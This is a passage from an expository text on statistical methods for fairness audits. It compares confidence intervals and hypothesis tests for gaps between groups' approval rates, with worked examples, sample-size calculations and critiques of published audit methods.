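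The extra width also makes the sum bound correct more often than its stated confidence level suggests. In the Census Income example, the margin of 4.57 points is 2.71 standard errors of the gap, and 99.3% of a normal distribution lies within that distance of the centre. Zhang and Wang state 90.25% confidence for the same margin, which is a valid minimum but puts the chance of error at almost 10% when it is about 0.7%.

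### Overlapping intervals

People often compare two groups by checking whether their confidence intervals overlap. The intervals $\hat p_1 \pm m_1$ and $\hat p_2 \pm m_2$ don't overlap exactly when $|\hat p_1 - \hat p_2| > m_1 + m_2$, which is also when the sum bound rules out a gap of zero. Anyone who declares a difference only when two 95% intervals don't overlap is therefore using the sum bound as a test of equal rates.

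The type I error of this test is far below 5%. If the standard errors are equal, the estimates have to differ by $\sqrt2\,z$ standard errors of the gap before the intervals separate. The blog post *overlapping confidence intervals* (2019) gives the resulting false-alarm rate as

$$2\big(1 - \Phi(\sqrt2\, z)\big),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$. For 95% intervals this is about 0.6%. *Contrasting Diversity Values*, a simulation study for ecologists, agrees closely: in a typical scenario with 10,000 runs, 95% intervals from identical populations overlapped 99.46% of the time.

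The overlap rule produces few false alarms, but it has less power than an ordinary 5% test. If a gap is large enough for the ordinary test to detect it in 80% of samples, the overlap rule detects it in only about 51%, assuming equal standard errors. Schenker and Gentleman point out that the standard test always finds a difference when the two intervals are separate, and may also find one when they overlap.

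Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2011), in *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions*, give a real example of how this can go wrong. In a medical trial, 34 children in cardiac arrest received a standard dose of epinephrine and another 34 received a high dose. Seven children survived for 24 hours in the standard-dose group and one in the high-dose group. The 95% Wilson intervals for the two survival rates, 10% to 37% and 0.5% to 15%, overlap. Yet six of the seven 95% intervals that Fagerland and colleagues calculate for the difference exclude zero. An auditor who found 7 approvals out of 34 in one group and 1 out of 34 in another would get the same intervals.

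Even if the rule had the right error rate, overlapping intervals would not show that the rates are equal, because an interval for the gap that contains zero also contains many other values. Wang's samples of 40 and 200 people, for instance, were compatible with both equal rates and a gap of 25 points.

Professionals often make the mistake of relying on the overlap rule. Lanzante reviewed a year of the *Journal of Climate* and found 17 articles that presented error bars when comparing two samples. Only two applied a proper two-sample test, and most of the others drew conclusions that their error bars did not support. *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars* (2005) reports an experiment in which 473 published researchers moved two means on a screen until they judged the difference to be just significant, and many showed severe misconceptions. Some recent AI evaluations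 avoid the mistake. *Performance of Cloud-Hosted Large Vision-Language Models on the Japanese National Examination* gives a Wilson interval for each model's accuracy, cautions against treating overlap as a comparison between models, and uses a separate method for differences between types of question.

The rule for comparing intervals by eye can be adjusted to agree better with a test. In the simulations, 84% intervals came closest to reproducing a 5% test, which fits the theoretical level of 83.4% for equal standard errors. Cumming (2008), in *Inference by eye*, keeps the 95% intervals but allows them to overlap by about half the average margin of error. Both adjustments depend on the standard errors being similar. For samples of 10,000 and 100, the matching level is about 93%, so no single confidence level suits every pair of groups. Wang recommends the simpler approach of calculating an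 interval for the gap itself when that is the quantity of interest.

### The Wald interval for a difference

The simplest direct interval puts the two estimated variances under one square root:

$$\hat D \pm z\sqrt{v_1 + v_2}$$

Here $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the estimated variances of the two groups' rates, each equal to $\hat p(1-\hat p)/n$ with that group's own rate and sample size.

In the Census Income example, the direct margin gives an interval from 15.9 to 22.5 points, compared with 14.6 to 23.8 for the sum of two 95% Wald margins. If the tolerance is 15 points, only the first interval is narrow enough to conclude that the gap exceeds it, because the second includes 15. Like the sum bound, the direct margin applies to the absolute gap.

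TestSGD could have used this formula by changing one line of its stopping rule. The change would have needed no new assumption, because Zhang and Wang's theorem already assumes independent samples. So TestSGD did not have to add the margins, even though its score is a difference between two estimates.

Like the Wald interval for a single rate, this one has zero width if neither sample contains any positives. If only one sample has none, the formula treats that group's rate as known exactly. With 10 people in each group, Fagerland and colleagues found coverage of 92% to 94% in most situations, and lower for rates below 5% or above 95%. Coverage generally reached about 95% only with 100 people per group, and unequal sample sizes made it worse. Agresti and Caffo (2000) found worse coverage with 10 people per group, below 93% in 88% of cases across a broad range of true rates.

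To fix this, they add one positive and one negative to each sample and apply the same formula. Coverage then fell below 93% in only 1% of cases. An auditor can make this adjustment by hand, and with 1,000 inputs per group, the adjustment moves the ends of the interval by less than 0.1 percentage points.

### Newcombe's interval

The statistician Robert Newcombe proposed a method that starts from the Wilson intervals and so avoids the zero-width problem. For the Census Income example it works like this:

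1. Calculate the two 95% Wilson intervals. They run from 25.60% to 31.17% for white men aged 40 to 59 and from 7.47% to 11.04% for everyone else.
2. The gap is small when the first rate is low and the second is high. The first interval extends 2.70 points below its estimate, and the second extends 1.94 points above. The square root of the summed squares is 3.33, so the lower end is $19.2 - 3.33 = 15.87$ points.
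3. The gap is large in the opposite case. The distances are then 2.87 and 1.63 points, which combine to 3.30, so the upper end is 22.50 points.

In symbols, with Wilson limits $L_1, U_1$ and $L_2, U_2$, the interval runs from

$$\hat D - \sqrt{(\hat p_1 - L_1)^2 + (U_2 - \hat p_2)^2} \quad\text{to}\quad \hat D + \sqrt{(U_1 - \hat p_1)^2 + (\hat p_2 - L_2)^2}.$$

The sum bound uses exactly the same four distances but adds them without squaring, which would put the lower end at 14.55.

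The reason for squaring lies in how the Wilson limits are defined. The lower limit $L_1$ is the rate at which the observed $\hat p_1$ is exactly $z$ standard errors away, so

$$(\hat p_1 - L_1)^2 = z^2\,\frac{L_1(1-L_1)}{n_1}.$$

Each squared distance is therefore $z^2$ times a variance, and the variances of independent estimates add. The Wald formula evaluates the variances at the observed rates, while Newcombe's method evaluates them at $L_1$ and $U_2$, which are plausible rates when the gap is near its lower end. *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Youden Index* writes the interval in this second form, as a "square-and-add" method, for a measure of how well a medical test separates the sick from the healthy.

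Newcombe published a comparison of eleven methods in 1998. He recommended this one because it was simple to calculate and performed remarkably well under a wide range of conditions, according to Donner and Zou (2002) in *Interval Estimation for a Difference Between Intraclass Kappa Statistics*. Later calculations by Fagerland and colleagues mostly support his recommendation. With 10 people per group, the interval's coverage was close to 95%, though sometimes below. With 40 per group, coverage was acceptable even when both rates were close to 0% or 100%. They found similar performance for the Miettinen–Nurminen interval, which is calculated by testing each candidate gap with the pair of rates that best fits the data at that gap. This requires a computer.

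Donner and Zou saw that nothing in the square-and-add step is specific to Wilson intervals or to rates. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are any two quantities with their own confidence limits, the lower end for their difference is

$$\hat\theta_1 - \hat\theta_2 - \sqrt{(\hat\theta_1 - L_1)^2 + (U_2 - \hat\theta_2)^2},$$

and the upper end follows in the same way. In 2002 they applied it to differences in how often pairs of doctors agree on a diagnosis, and simulated coverage stayed very close to 95% with as few as 25 patients per group. In 2008 they set it out as a general method. An R package in CRAN, the main repository of software for the R language, lists it under the name MOVER, for "method of variance estimates recovery".

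This is useful to an auditor who has only a published report with an interval for each group. Schenker and Gentleman would allow the overlap method when the information for a better one is unavailable, but two estimates and their limits are all that the square-and-add method requires, provided that the samples are independent. If they aren't, the auditor also needs the correlation $r$ between the two estimates. The expression under the root for the lower end then becomes

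$$(\hat\theta_1 - L_1)^2 + (U_2 - \hat\theta_2)^2 - 2r(\hat\theta_1 - L_1)(U_2 - \hat\theta_2).$$

### Exact intervals

None of these direct intervals guarantees 95% coverage. An exact interval is hard to construct because the gap alone doesn't determine how likely the data are. A true gap of 10 points could mean rates of 10% and 0%, or 50% and 40%, and the sampling error is larger in the second case. The unknown level of the rates is a *nuisance parameter*, meaning that it affects the error probability even though the auditor isn't trying to estimate it.

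*Exact unconditional intervals* deal with this by taking the worst case:

1. Pick a candidate gap $D_0$ and a first rate $p_1$, which together fix the second rate at $p_1 - D_0$.
2. Using exact binomial probabilities, add up the chances of all pairs of counts that are at least as far from $D_0$ as the observed pair.
3. Repeat for every possible $p_1$ and keep the largest total.
4. Include $D_0$ in the interval if this total is above $\alpha$.

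The true level of the rates is among those tried, so coverage can't fall below 95%. How far it rises above 95% depends on how the second step measures distance from $D_0$. The Santner–Snell interval uses the raw difference between the estimates and gives −7 to 41 points in the epinephrine trial. The Agresti–Min interval divides that difference by its standard error and gives 2 to 35 points, only slightly wider than Newcombe's 2 to 34. Fagerland and colleagues found the Agresti–Min interval generally better in small samples, especially for rates close to 0% or 100%.

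The drawback of exact intervals is the amount of computation they can require. Two groups of 34 can produce 1,225 different pairs of counts, and two groups of 1,000 can produce about a million. The probability of each pair depends on both the candidate gap and the first group's rate, so it has to be calculated for every combination of the two. The Berger–Boos procedure shortens the search by considering only rates that are plausible given the data, and subtracts a tiny amount from the error allowance to compensate. Exact intervals make most sense for small groups, where the approximations are least reliable and the computation is light.

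### Hoeffding's inequality for the difference

A guarantee at every sample size is also available from a short formula. The general form of Hoeffding's inequality, as MathWorld states it, allows each variable its own range. Write the estimated gap as a single sum, in which each decision in group 1 contributes 0 or $1/n_1$ and each decision in group 2 contributes 0 or $-1/n_2$. The squared ranges add up to

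$$n_1\cdot\frac{1}{n_1^2} + n_2\cdot\frac{1}{n_2^2} = \frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2},$$

and the inequality becomes

$$\Pr(|\hat D - D| \ge t) \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2t^2}{1/n_1 + 1/n_2}\right).$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\alpha$ gives the margin:

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}$$

With 1,000 people in each group and 95% confidence, the direct margin is 6.1 points, while the sum bound of Godinot and colleagues gives 9.4. For samples of 10,000 and 100, the direct margin is 13.6 points, compared with 29.6 from their main formula and 16.3 from the tighter version in their appendix. The direct margin requires the two groups' samples to be independent.

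*Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (Taufiq, Ton and Liu, 2024) applies Hoeffding's inequality directly to a model's accuracy, which is a single average, but uses a separate subsampling method for the gap between groups. The general form of the inequality also covers the gap if the number of people sampled from each group is treated as fixed.

### The bootstrap

The bootstrap computes an interval by simulation instead of a formula. The auditor draws $n_1$ decisions at random, with replacement, from the first group's sample and $n_2$ from the second's, and calculates the gap between the two rates. After several thousand repetitions, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these gaps are the ends of a 95% interval.

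Bootstrapping adds little for a plain difference between two rates. The resampled counts follow binomial distributions with the observed rates, so in large samples the result is almost the same as the Wald interval. A sample with no positives can only produce resamples with no positives, so the bootstrap fails in this case, as the Wald formula does. Wang's suggestion that a bootstrap interval may be easier to justify when the groups are small is therefore doubtful for rates. The bootstrap can also fail badly with skewed data. When Donner and Zou simulated samples of 20 observations from a very skewed distribution, of a kind common in health costs, the percentile bootstrap's 95% interval covered the true mean 62% of the time, compared with 97% for their own method.

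The bootstrap is more useful for measures that have no convenient formula, such as a gap in median waiting times.

### Two sources of width

At a common 95% confidence level, the methods give these intervals for the Census Income example, where the estimated gap is 19.2 points:

| Method | Interval (points) | Width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald, for the difference | 15.9 to 22.5 | 6.6 | Approximate, low in small samples |
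| Agresti–Caffo | 15.8 to 22.5 | 6.6 | Approximate |
| Newcombe | 15.9 to 22.5 | 6.6 | Approximate |
| Miettinen–Nurminen | 15.9 to 22.5 | 6.6 | Approximate |
| Sum of two Wald margins | 14.0 to 24.4 | 10.5 | About 99.8% here |
| Sum bound from Clopper–Pearson limits | 13.8 to 24.5 | 10.7 | At least 95% |
| Hoeffding, for the difference | 13.1 to 25.3 | 12.1 | At least 95% |
| Sum of two Hoeffding margins | 9.8 to 28.6 | 18.7 | At least 95% |

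The sum bounds here use a 97.5% interval for each group, as the union bound requires. With samples this large, the choice among the first four methods makes no practical difference.

The widest interval is almost three times as wide as the narrowest, for two reasons. First, adding the margins multiplies the width by 1.58 for Wald margins and 1.54 for Hoeffding margins. Most of the Wald figure comes from the triangle's factor of 1.38, and the rest comes from raising each group's confidence level to 97.5%. Second, Hoeffding's inequality does not use the observed rates, which multiplies the width of the direct interval by 1.83 here. If both rates were 50%, the factor would be 1.39.

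Adding margins and using a distribution-free bound each widen the interval, and an auditor can avoid either one without avoiding the other. TestSGD adds margins but doesn't use a distribution-free bound, while Godinot and colleagues do both. In the table, adding Clopper–Pearson limits gives a narrower interval than applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the difference, although both guarantee 95% coverage. The Clopper–Pearson limits take account of how low the observed rates are, which in this example narrows the interval more than adding the limits widens it.

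### The cost in sample size

An interval that is wider by some factor takes that factor squared in extra data to narrow again, so a factor of $\sqrt2$ doubles the sample. These are the numbers of people needed in each group for a margin of 5 points:

| Method | Stated confidence | Both rates 50% | Rates of 28.3% and 9.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald, for the difference | 95% | 769 | 439 |
| Sum of two 95% Wald margins | 90.25% | 1,537 | 838 |
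| Sum of two 97.5% Wald margins | 95% | 2,010 | 1,095 |
| Hoeffding, for the difference | 95% | 1,476 | 1,476 |
| Sum of two Hoeffding margins | 95% | 3,506 | 3,506 |

The second row shows TestSGD's rule, which also sets a minimum of 1,000 inputs. For rates near 50%, the rule uses twice as many inputs as the Wald interval for the difference. It also uses slightly more than the direct Hoeffding bound, even though that bound has a higher stated confidence and doesn't depend on a normal approximation.

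For a tool that generates its own inputs, the extra inputs that the sum bound requires only take some computing time. They matter more when each observation is a person whose records someone has to obtain, or when the tolerance is close to the estimate. With the earlier tolerance of 17 points, for example, the Wald interval for the difference would need about 2,270 inputs per group, instead of 4,300, to decide whether the difference exceeds the tolerance. The gain is smaller in an unbalanced audit. With 10,000 people in one group and 100 in the other, switching from the sum of two 95% margins to the direct interval reduces the margin about as much as enlarging both samples by 20%.

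### When adding the margins is still right

The direct formulas above assume independent samples, unless the auditor knows the correlation. If the errors in the two groups' estimated rates tend to go in opposite directions, the variance of the gap is larger than the sum of the two variances, and the direct interval is too narrow. This could happen if a lender approves a fixed number of loans each month, since every approval in one group leaves one fewer for the other. With a correlation of −0.5 in the Census Income example, the coverage of the 95% Wald interval for the difference would drop to about 90%.

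The sum bound doesn't have this weakness, because the standard error of a difference is at most the sum of the two standard errors, whatever the correlation between the errors. It equals the sum only when the errors are perfectly negatively correlated. So if the estimated gap is roughly normal, the sum of two ordinary 95% margins has at least 95% coverage, and the auditor doesn't need to raise each group's level to 97.5%. Without the normal approximation, the union bound guarantees at least 90% coverage.

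The sum bound can't correct for dependence among observations within a group, because it requires a valid margin for each group's rate. In *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023) monitor a simulated bank whose loans change its customers' credit scores, so every observation depends on earlier ones. They had to derive new error bounds for that setting.

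Adding margins, or more generally combining the ends of the groups' intervals, also works for measures more complicated than a difference. If every rate is within its interval, any quantity calculated from the rates lies between the smallest and largest values that those intervals permit. For the ratio of the two rates in the Census Income example, the 95% Clopper–Pearson limits give

$$\frac{7.39}{31.20} \approx 0.24 \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{11.06}{25.53} \approx 0.43,$$

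with at least 90% confidence and no further theory. Statisticians have tighter intervals for ratios, and *Approximate confidence intervals for a linear combination of binomial proportions* covers weighted sums of several rates. But Themis's score, the highest rate among many groups minus the lowest, is neither, since the groups with the highest and lowest rates can change from one sample to the next. The Wald formula for a difference assumes that the auditor chose the two groups before seeing the data. The sum bound holds whichever groups come out highest and lowest, as long as the error allowance covers all of them.

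## Fixed-sample tests of equal rates, and what they leave undecided

The two-proportion z-test, Fisher's exact test and the permutation test are three long-established tests of whether two groups' rates are equal. Each needs only the number of favourable decisions and the sample size in each group, and the auditor has to set the sample sizes in advance. Each must also account for a nuisance parameter, the unknown rate that the two groups share if their rates are equal.

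Two invented audits show how the tests behave. In the small audit, a system approves 30 of 100 people in one group and 20 of 100 in the other, a gap of 10 points. In the large audit, it approves 5,000 of 10,000 and 4,800 of 10,000, a gap of 2 points.

### The two-proportion z-test

If the two groups share one rate, the best estimate of it comes from all the data together:

$$\bar p = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{n_1 + n_2}$$

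Statisticians call this *pooling*. The test statistic is the estimated gap divided by the standard error that follows from the pooled rate:

$$z = \frac{\hat p_1 - \hat p_2}{\sqrt{\bar p(1-\bar p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

When the rates are equal, $z$ approximately follows a standard normal distribution whatever the common rate is, so the auditor doesn't need to know that rate. They reject equality at the 5% level if $z$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

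In the small audit, the pooled rate is 25% and the standard error is 6.12 points, so $z$ is 1.63 and the auditor can't reject equality. The *p-value*, the chance of a difference at least this large if the rates are equal, is 0.10. In the large audit, the pooled rate is 49% and the standard error is 0.71 points, so $z$ is 2.83, the p-value is 0.005, and the auditor rejects equality.

The z-test assumes independent decisions, independent samples and counts large enough for the normal approximation. Pooling makes it more reliable than the Wald formula when one group has no favourable decisions. With 0 approvals out of 20 in one group and 5 out of 20 in the other, the Wald formula assigns no sampling error to the first group's rate, whereas the z-test uses the pooled rate of 12.5% to estimate sampling error for both groups.

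### Fisher's exact test

Fisher's exact test, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher, removes the common rate from the calculation altogether. Suppose that the two groups contain $N$ people in total, that $K$ of them receive the favourable decision, and that everyone has the same chance $p$ of receiving it. Any particular set of $K$ successful people then has probability $p^K(1-p)^{N-K}$, which is the same for every set. So once the auditor takes the total $K$ as given, all sets of $K$ people are equally likely and $p$ drops out. The chance that exactly $x_1$ of them belong to group 1 is a matter of counting:

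$$\Pr(x_1 \mid K) = \frac{\binom{n_1}{x_1}\binom{n_2}{K-x_1}}{\binom{N}{K}}$$

Taking the total as given is called *conditioning*. In the small audit, the system approves 50 of 200 people. If it gave out those approvals without regard to group, the first group would receive 30 or more with probability 7.06%, and 20 or fewer with the same probability. The p-value is the sum of these two probabilities, 0.14.

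The test needs no normal approximation, so its false-alarm rate is at most 5% at any sample size. But the rate is often well below 5%, because counts are whole numbers. With 50 approvals in total, a split of 31 to 19 or a more lopsided one occurs by chance in 7.2% of cases, which is above the 5% limit. The auditor can therefore reject only if the split is 32 to 18 or more lopsided, which occurs by chance in 3.3% of cases. This makes the test conservative and reduces its power.

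### The permutation test

The permutation test gets its answer by shuffling:

1. Put all 200 decisions in one list, with each person's group beside the decision.
2. Shuffle the group labels, keeping 100 of each.
3. Calculate the difference between the two relabelled groups' rates.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the difference is at least as large as the real one, in either direction.

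Each shuffle randomly divides the same 50 approvals between two groups of 100, exactly as Fisher's test assumes. With enough shuffles, the p-value therefore approaches 0.14, the same value Fisher's test gives.

| Test | How it handles the common rate | Small audit (10 points) | Large audit (2 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| z-test | Estimates it from the pooled data | p = 0.102 | p = 0.0047 |
| Fisher's exact test | Conditions on the total | p = 0.141 | p = 0.0049 |
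| Permutation test | Keeps the total fixed while shuffling | p ≈ 0.141 | p ≈ 0.0049 |

Shuffling works for any measure, such as the average size of a loan. But Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, object that permutation methods assume identical data distributions across groups. This assumption is harmless for yes-or-no decisions, because two groups with the same rate have the same distribution. With loan sizes, two groups can have the same average but different spreads. Suppose that loans vary twice as much in a group of 100 as in a group of 1,000. Shuffling mixes the two spreads, so the shuffled differences vary too little, and a 5% test rejects equal averages about 25% of the time when the averages are equal.

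### Why pooling works only under equality

Pooling has the same weakness once the rates differ, because the pooled rate then matches neither group's rate. For example, with samples of 10,000 and 100 and true rates of 10% and 50%, the pooled rate is about 10.4%, close to the large group's, and it gives a standard error of 3.1 points for the gap. The correct standard error is 5.0 points, because nearly all of the error comes from the small group, and variance is highest at a rate of 50%. A "95%" interval built on the pooled standard error would contain the true gap only about 77% of the time.

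The pooled formula for the standard error works for a test of equality, which needs the right standard error only when the rates are equal. But an auditor can't use it for an interval, or for testing whether a gap exceeds a nonzero tolerance.

Conditioning doesn't carry over either. When the rates differ, the distribution of $x_1$ given the total depends on the *odds ratio*,

$$\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_2(1-p_1)},$$

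and a single gap can correspond to many odds ratios. A 10-point gap gives an odds ratio of 1.5 if the rates are 50% and 40%, but 12.2 if they are 11% and 1%. So the unknown level of the rates, which conditioning had removed, comes back as soon as the null hypothesis is a gap of 10 points instead of zero.

### Was TestSGD right about hypothesis tests?

In their remark about hypothesis testing, Zhang and Wang cite only work on sequential tests, starting with Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). Wald's basic test is a way to choose between two specific values of a single rate, such as 10% and 15%.

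Their remark is correct for tests of that kind, sequential or not. A test of one proportion needs a known value to compare it with, and an auditor who uses the other group's estimate instead ignores the sampling error in that estimate. In the small audit, testing 30 out of 100 against a "known" rate of 20% gives a standard error of 4 points, a $z$ of 2.5 and a p-value of 0.012. The result looks significant only because the calculation leaves out the error in the 20%.

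The z-test is designed to test a difference between two estimates, and it needs only what TestSGD already has, so the remark is wrong if it means that no suitable test exists. In Zhang and Wang's example, with 283 and 91 positives, each out of 1,000, $z$ is 11.0.

Even Wald's own methods could handle two unknown rates. R-bloggers' *Sequential Analysis* (2015) describes how he compared two processes by pairing their trials and discarding every pair in which both had the same result. Among the remaining pairs, the first process is the successful one with probability

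$$\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1)},$$

which is exactly 50% if the rates are equal, whatever their common value. Pairing thus turns a comparison of two unknown rates into a test of one proportion against a known value. In the Census Income example, random pairing of the 1,000 inputs from each group would leave about 322 pairs with different labels, and in about 257 of them the white man aged 40 to 59 would have the positive one. The $z$ for 257 out of 322 against 50% is 10.7, so discarding two thirds of the pairs costs almost nothing. R-bloggers likewise call the loss of efficiency "tiny" when the events are rare.

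Zhang and Wang want to report how large the gap is and compare it with a tolerance. A test of equal rates does neither, which is a better reason to prefer an error bound than the one they give.

### Two audits and a tolerance of 5 points

Suppose that the auditor will accept gaps of up to 5 points. The ordinary Wald intervals for the difference, worked out from each group's own rate, show what the two audits have established:

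| | Estimated gap | Test of equality | 95% interval for the gap | Is the gap above 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small audit | 10 points | Not rejected | −1.9 to 21.9 points | Undecided |
| Large audit | 2 points | Rejected | 0.6 to 3.4 points | No |

An auditor who treated rejection as a finding of discrimination would fail the system in the large audit, whose gap is almost certainly acceptable, and pass the system in the small one, whose gap may be more than 20 points. The test is valid in both cases, but it checks whether chance alone could plausibly explain the difference, while the auditor wanted to know whether the difference is too big.

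A p-value doesn't measure the size of the gap, because it also depends on the sample size. If the small audit had covered 1,000 people per group and found the same rates of 30% and 20%, $z$ would have risen from 1.63 to 5.16.

Failing to reject the hypothesis of equal rates does not show that the rates are equal. If the true rates are 30% and 20%, a test with 100 people per group will miss the 10-point difference about 63% of the time.

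### How many people a test needs

An auditor can calculate the power before collecting any data. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, provide formulas for this, having found little guidance that applied directly to fairness measures. For a two-sided 5% test of equality with 80% power, the reasoning is short. The test rejects when the estimated gap is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the estimate to clear that line in 80% of samples, the true gap has to be a further 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.80 in all. Setting the gap equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for the total sample size gives

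$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{D^2}\left(\frac{\sigma_1^2}{w} + \frac{\sigma_2^2}{1-w}\right),$$

where $D$ is the gap the auditor wants to be able to detect, $w$ is the share of the sample that comes from group 1, and $\sigma_g^2$ is the variance of a single decision in group $g$. For demographic parity, that variance is $p_g(1-p_g)$. The total is smallest when each group's share is proportional to its standard deviation, so $w = \sigma_1/(\sigma_1+\sigma_2)$.

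Singh and colleagues apply this to a model that predicts whether people in the American Community Survey earn more than 50,000 dollars. The model makes a positive prediction for 34.8% of Black or African American people and 44.0% of white people, and the variances of its predictions are 0.227 and 0.246, respectively. Detecting a gap of 9.3 points requires about 855 people, split almost evenly between the groups.

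Black or African American people make up about 7% of the data, so a simple random sample would contain very few of them. With $w$ at 7%, the formula gives about 3,200 people, nearly four times as many as the even split requires for the same power.

Other fairness measures can need far more data. The gap in true positive rates, the equal-opportunity measure, is larger, at 11 points. Detecting it still takes 1,379 people, because only those who earn more than 50,000 dollars count towards it. The gap in negative predictive value, the share of people predicted to have a low income who actually have one, is 0.3 points, and detecting it takes 846,671 people.

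In their tutorial, Singh and colleagues set up a one-sided test, whose alternative is that the gap exceeds a limit, but they use the two-sided critical value of 1.96. The false-alarm rate is therefore 2.5% instead of the stated 5%. A one-sided 5% test would need about 670 people instead of 855.

The small audit would need about 290 people per group to detect a 10-point gap with 80% power. The large audit's 10,000 people per group are just enough to detect a 2-point gap with the same power. Detecting a gap of a tenth of a point would take about 4 million people per group, which a company that logs every decision could collect. Few real systems have group rates that close, so an auditor with enough data can expect to reject equality for almost any system.

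### Different tests for large and small groups

Ferrara and colleagues want auditors to give up fixed thresholds and define a fairness violation as a rejected test of equality. Their method compares a group with everyone outside it and chooses the test according to the amount of data:

1. Count the favourable and unfavourable decisions inside and outside the group, which gives four counts.
2. If all four are at least 30, divide the estimated gap by the unpooled standard error. This *Wald test* rejects equality exactly when the Wald interval for the difference excludes zero.
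3. If any count is below 30, use a Bayesian model. It begins with a flat *prior*, under which every combination of the four underlying shares is equally plausible, and updates this in the light of the counts. The computer then draws many possible gaps from the result. The middle 95% of them form a *credible interval*, and the auditor rejects equality if it excludes zero.

The second method is there because the Wald formula fails in small groups. These are some of the intervals that Ferrara and colleagues calculated for an income-prediction model and the Adult dataset, in percentage points:

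| Group compared with everyone else | Members | Wald interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18, race "Other" | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to 48.8 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −27.1 to 4.1 | −17.6 to 17.6 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

With two girls, the Wald interval is barely a percentage point wide and excludes zero. The model evidently predicted a low income for both, so their estimated variance is zero and the interval reflects only the error in everyone else's rate. The Bayesian interval is 68 percentage points wide and includes zero. For the two larger groups, the methods give nearly the same intervals.

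Ferrara and colleagues then compared their method with a fixed threshold of 10 points, using the Adult and COMPAS datasets and 20 random splits into training and test data. In some small groups, the estimated gap exceeded the threshold, but the interval was too wide to rule out equality. In one COMPAS group, the gap exceeded the threshold in about half of the splits, while the test had the same result in all of them. In a large Adult group, the gap was below the threshold, but the test rejected equality.

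They also varied the count at which the method switches to the Wald test. Across all splits and groups of the Adult data, the method reported 1,159 violations when it switched at 1 and 1,097 when it switched at 20. The number hardly changed at higher counts, which supports their choice of 30.

We can't tell from these experiments how often the method is wrong, because nobody knows the true gaps in the benchmark data. A flat prior doesn't keep the false-alarm rate at 5%, although Ferrara and colleagues call their Bayesian intervals "calibrated for any sample size". Suppose a system approves 10% of a large population, and one group has a single member. If the system approves that person, the credible interval for the group's rate runs from 16% to 99%. The interval excludes 10%, so the method flags the group as unfairly advantaged. If the system treats the group like everyone else, this false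 alarm occurs 10% of the time.

In the large-group result, the threshold missed a violation only if the auditor objects to gaps of 10 points or less. Ferrara and colleagues count the result as a missed violation, and they consider the new criterion less arbitrary because it adjusts to group size. But replacing the tolerance with a significance level means testing whether the gap is zero instead of whether it is too large. The auditor has to decide which question to ask, and collecting more data doesn't settle that.

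### Groups too small for any disparity to show

The minimum of 35 members that Ferrara and colleagues found for a system that refuses 90% of the population follows from a short calculation. Let $r$ be the share of everyone else that the system refuses, and suppose that it refuses all $n$ members of a group. Starting from a flat prior, the probability that the group's true approval rate is nonetheless higher than everyone else's is

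$$r^{\,n+1}.$$

The auditor can reject equality once this falls to 2.5%. With $r = 0.9$, it is 2.503% for 34 members, just too high, and 2.25% for 35. The same formula gives the minimum for other refusal rates:

| Refusal rate among everyone else | Smallest group in which refusing everyone is detectable |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 70% | 10 |
| 80% | 16 |
| 90% | 35 |
| 95% | 71 |
| 99% | 367 |

Selective systems are therefore the hardest to audit for disadvantage. If an employer's screening tool turns down 99% of applicants, it can turn down all 300 applicants from one group and the auditor still can't reject the hypothesis of equal rates, because equal rates would give that group only three approvals on average.

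The minimum sizes apply when the system never approves anyone in the group, and detecting a smaller disparity takes more data. Suppose the system approves 10% of everyone else but only 2% of a group with 35 members. The auditor can reject equality only if none of the 35 is approved, which happens in 49% of samples. The test would therefore miss this fivefold difference about half the time.

In the doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (June 2026), Ferrara calls the region below the minimum a "no-power zone". The thesis reprints the 2025 paper, so it isn't independent confirmation. Auditors can use the calculation to decide beforehand which groups they can test at all. Reporting "no significant disparity" for a group in the no-power zone would be misleading, because no set of refusals could have produced a different result.

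### Certifying fairness when a test fails to reject

Tang and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion when a test doesn't reject the null hypothesis. In their certification procedure, the null hypothesis is that the disparity is zero in every group examined. If the p-value is below 0.05, the model fails. Otherwise, the procedure outputs "Model fairness certified".

They base the p-value on *empirical likelihood*, a method that measures how far one would have to distort the data to make the disparity disappear. Each of the $n$ observations starts with a weight of $1/n$. The method then searches for new weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, remove every disparity from the weighted data and have the largest possible product. The test statistic is

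$$-2\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log(n w_i),$$

which is zero if the weights don't have to change and grows as they move away from $1/n$. If there is no real disparity, the statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution, a standard curve whose shape here depends on the number of groups.

Tang and colleagues make a good case for their statistical method, which works for any measure of performance, assumes no particular distribution and needs no separate variance estimate. In simulations with 2,000 observations and two groups, their 95% confidence regions contained the true disparities 94.8% of the time, compared with 90.0% for a bootstrap method. They also derived a simplified version that is far faster. With 4,000 observations and ten groups, a full set of simulations took about 50 minutes with the bootstrap, 28 with their standard version and roughly two seconds with the simplified one. On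 certification, they argue that auditors need to verify compliance as well as find violations, and that their test limits the chance of wrongly failing a fair model to about 5%.

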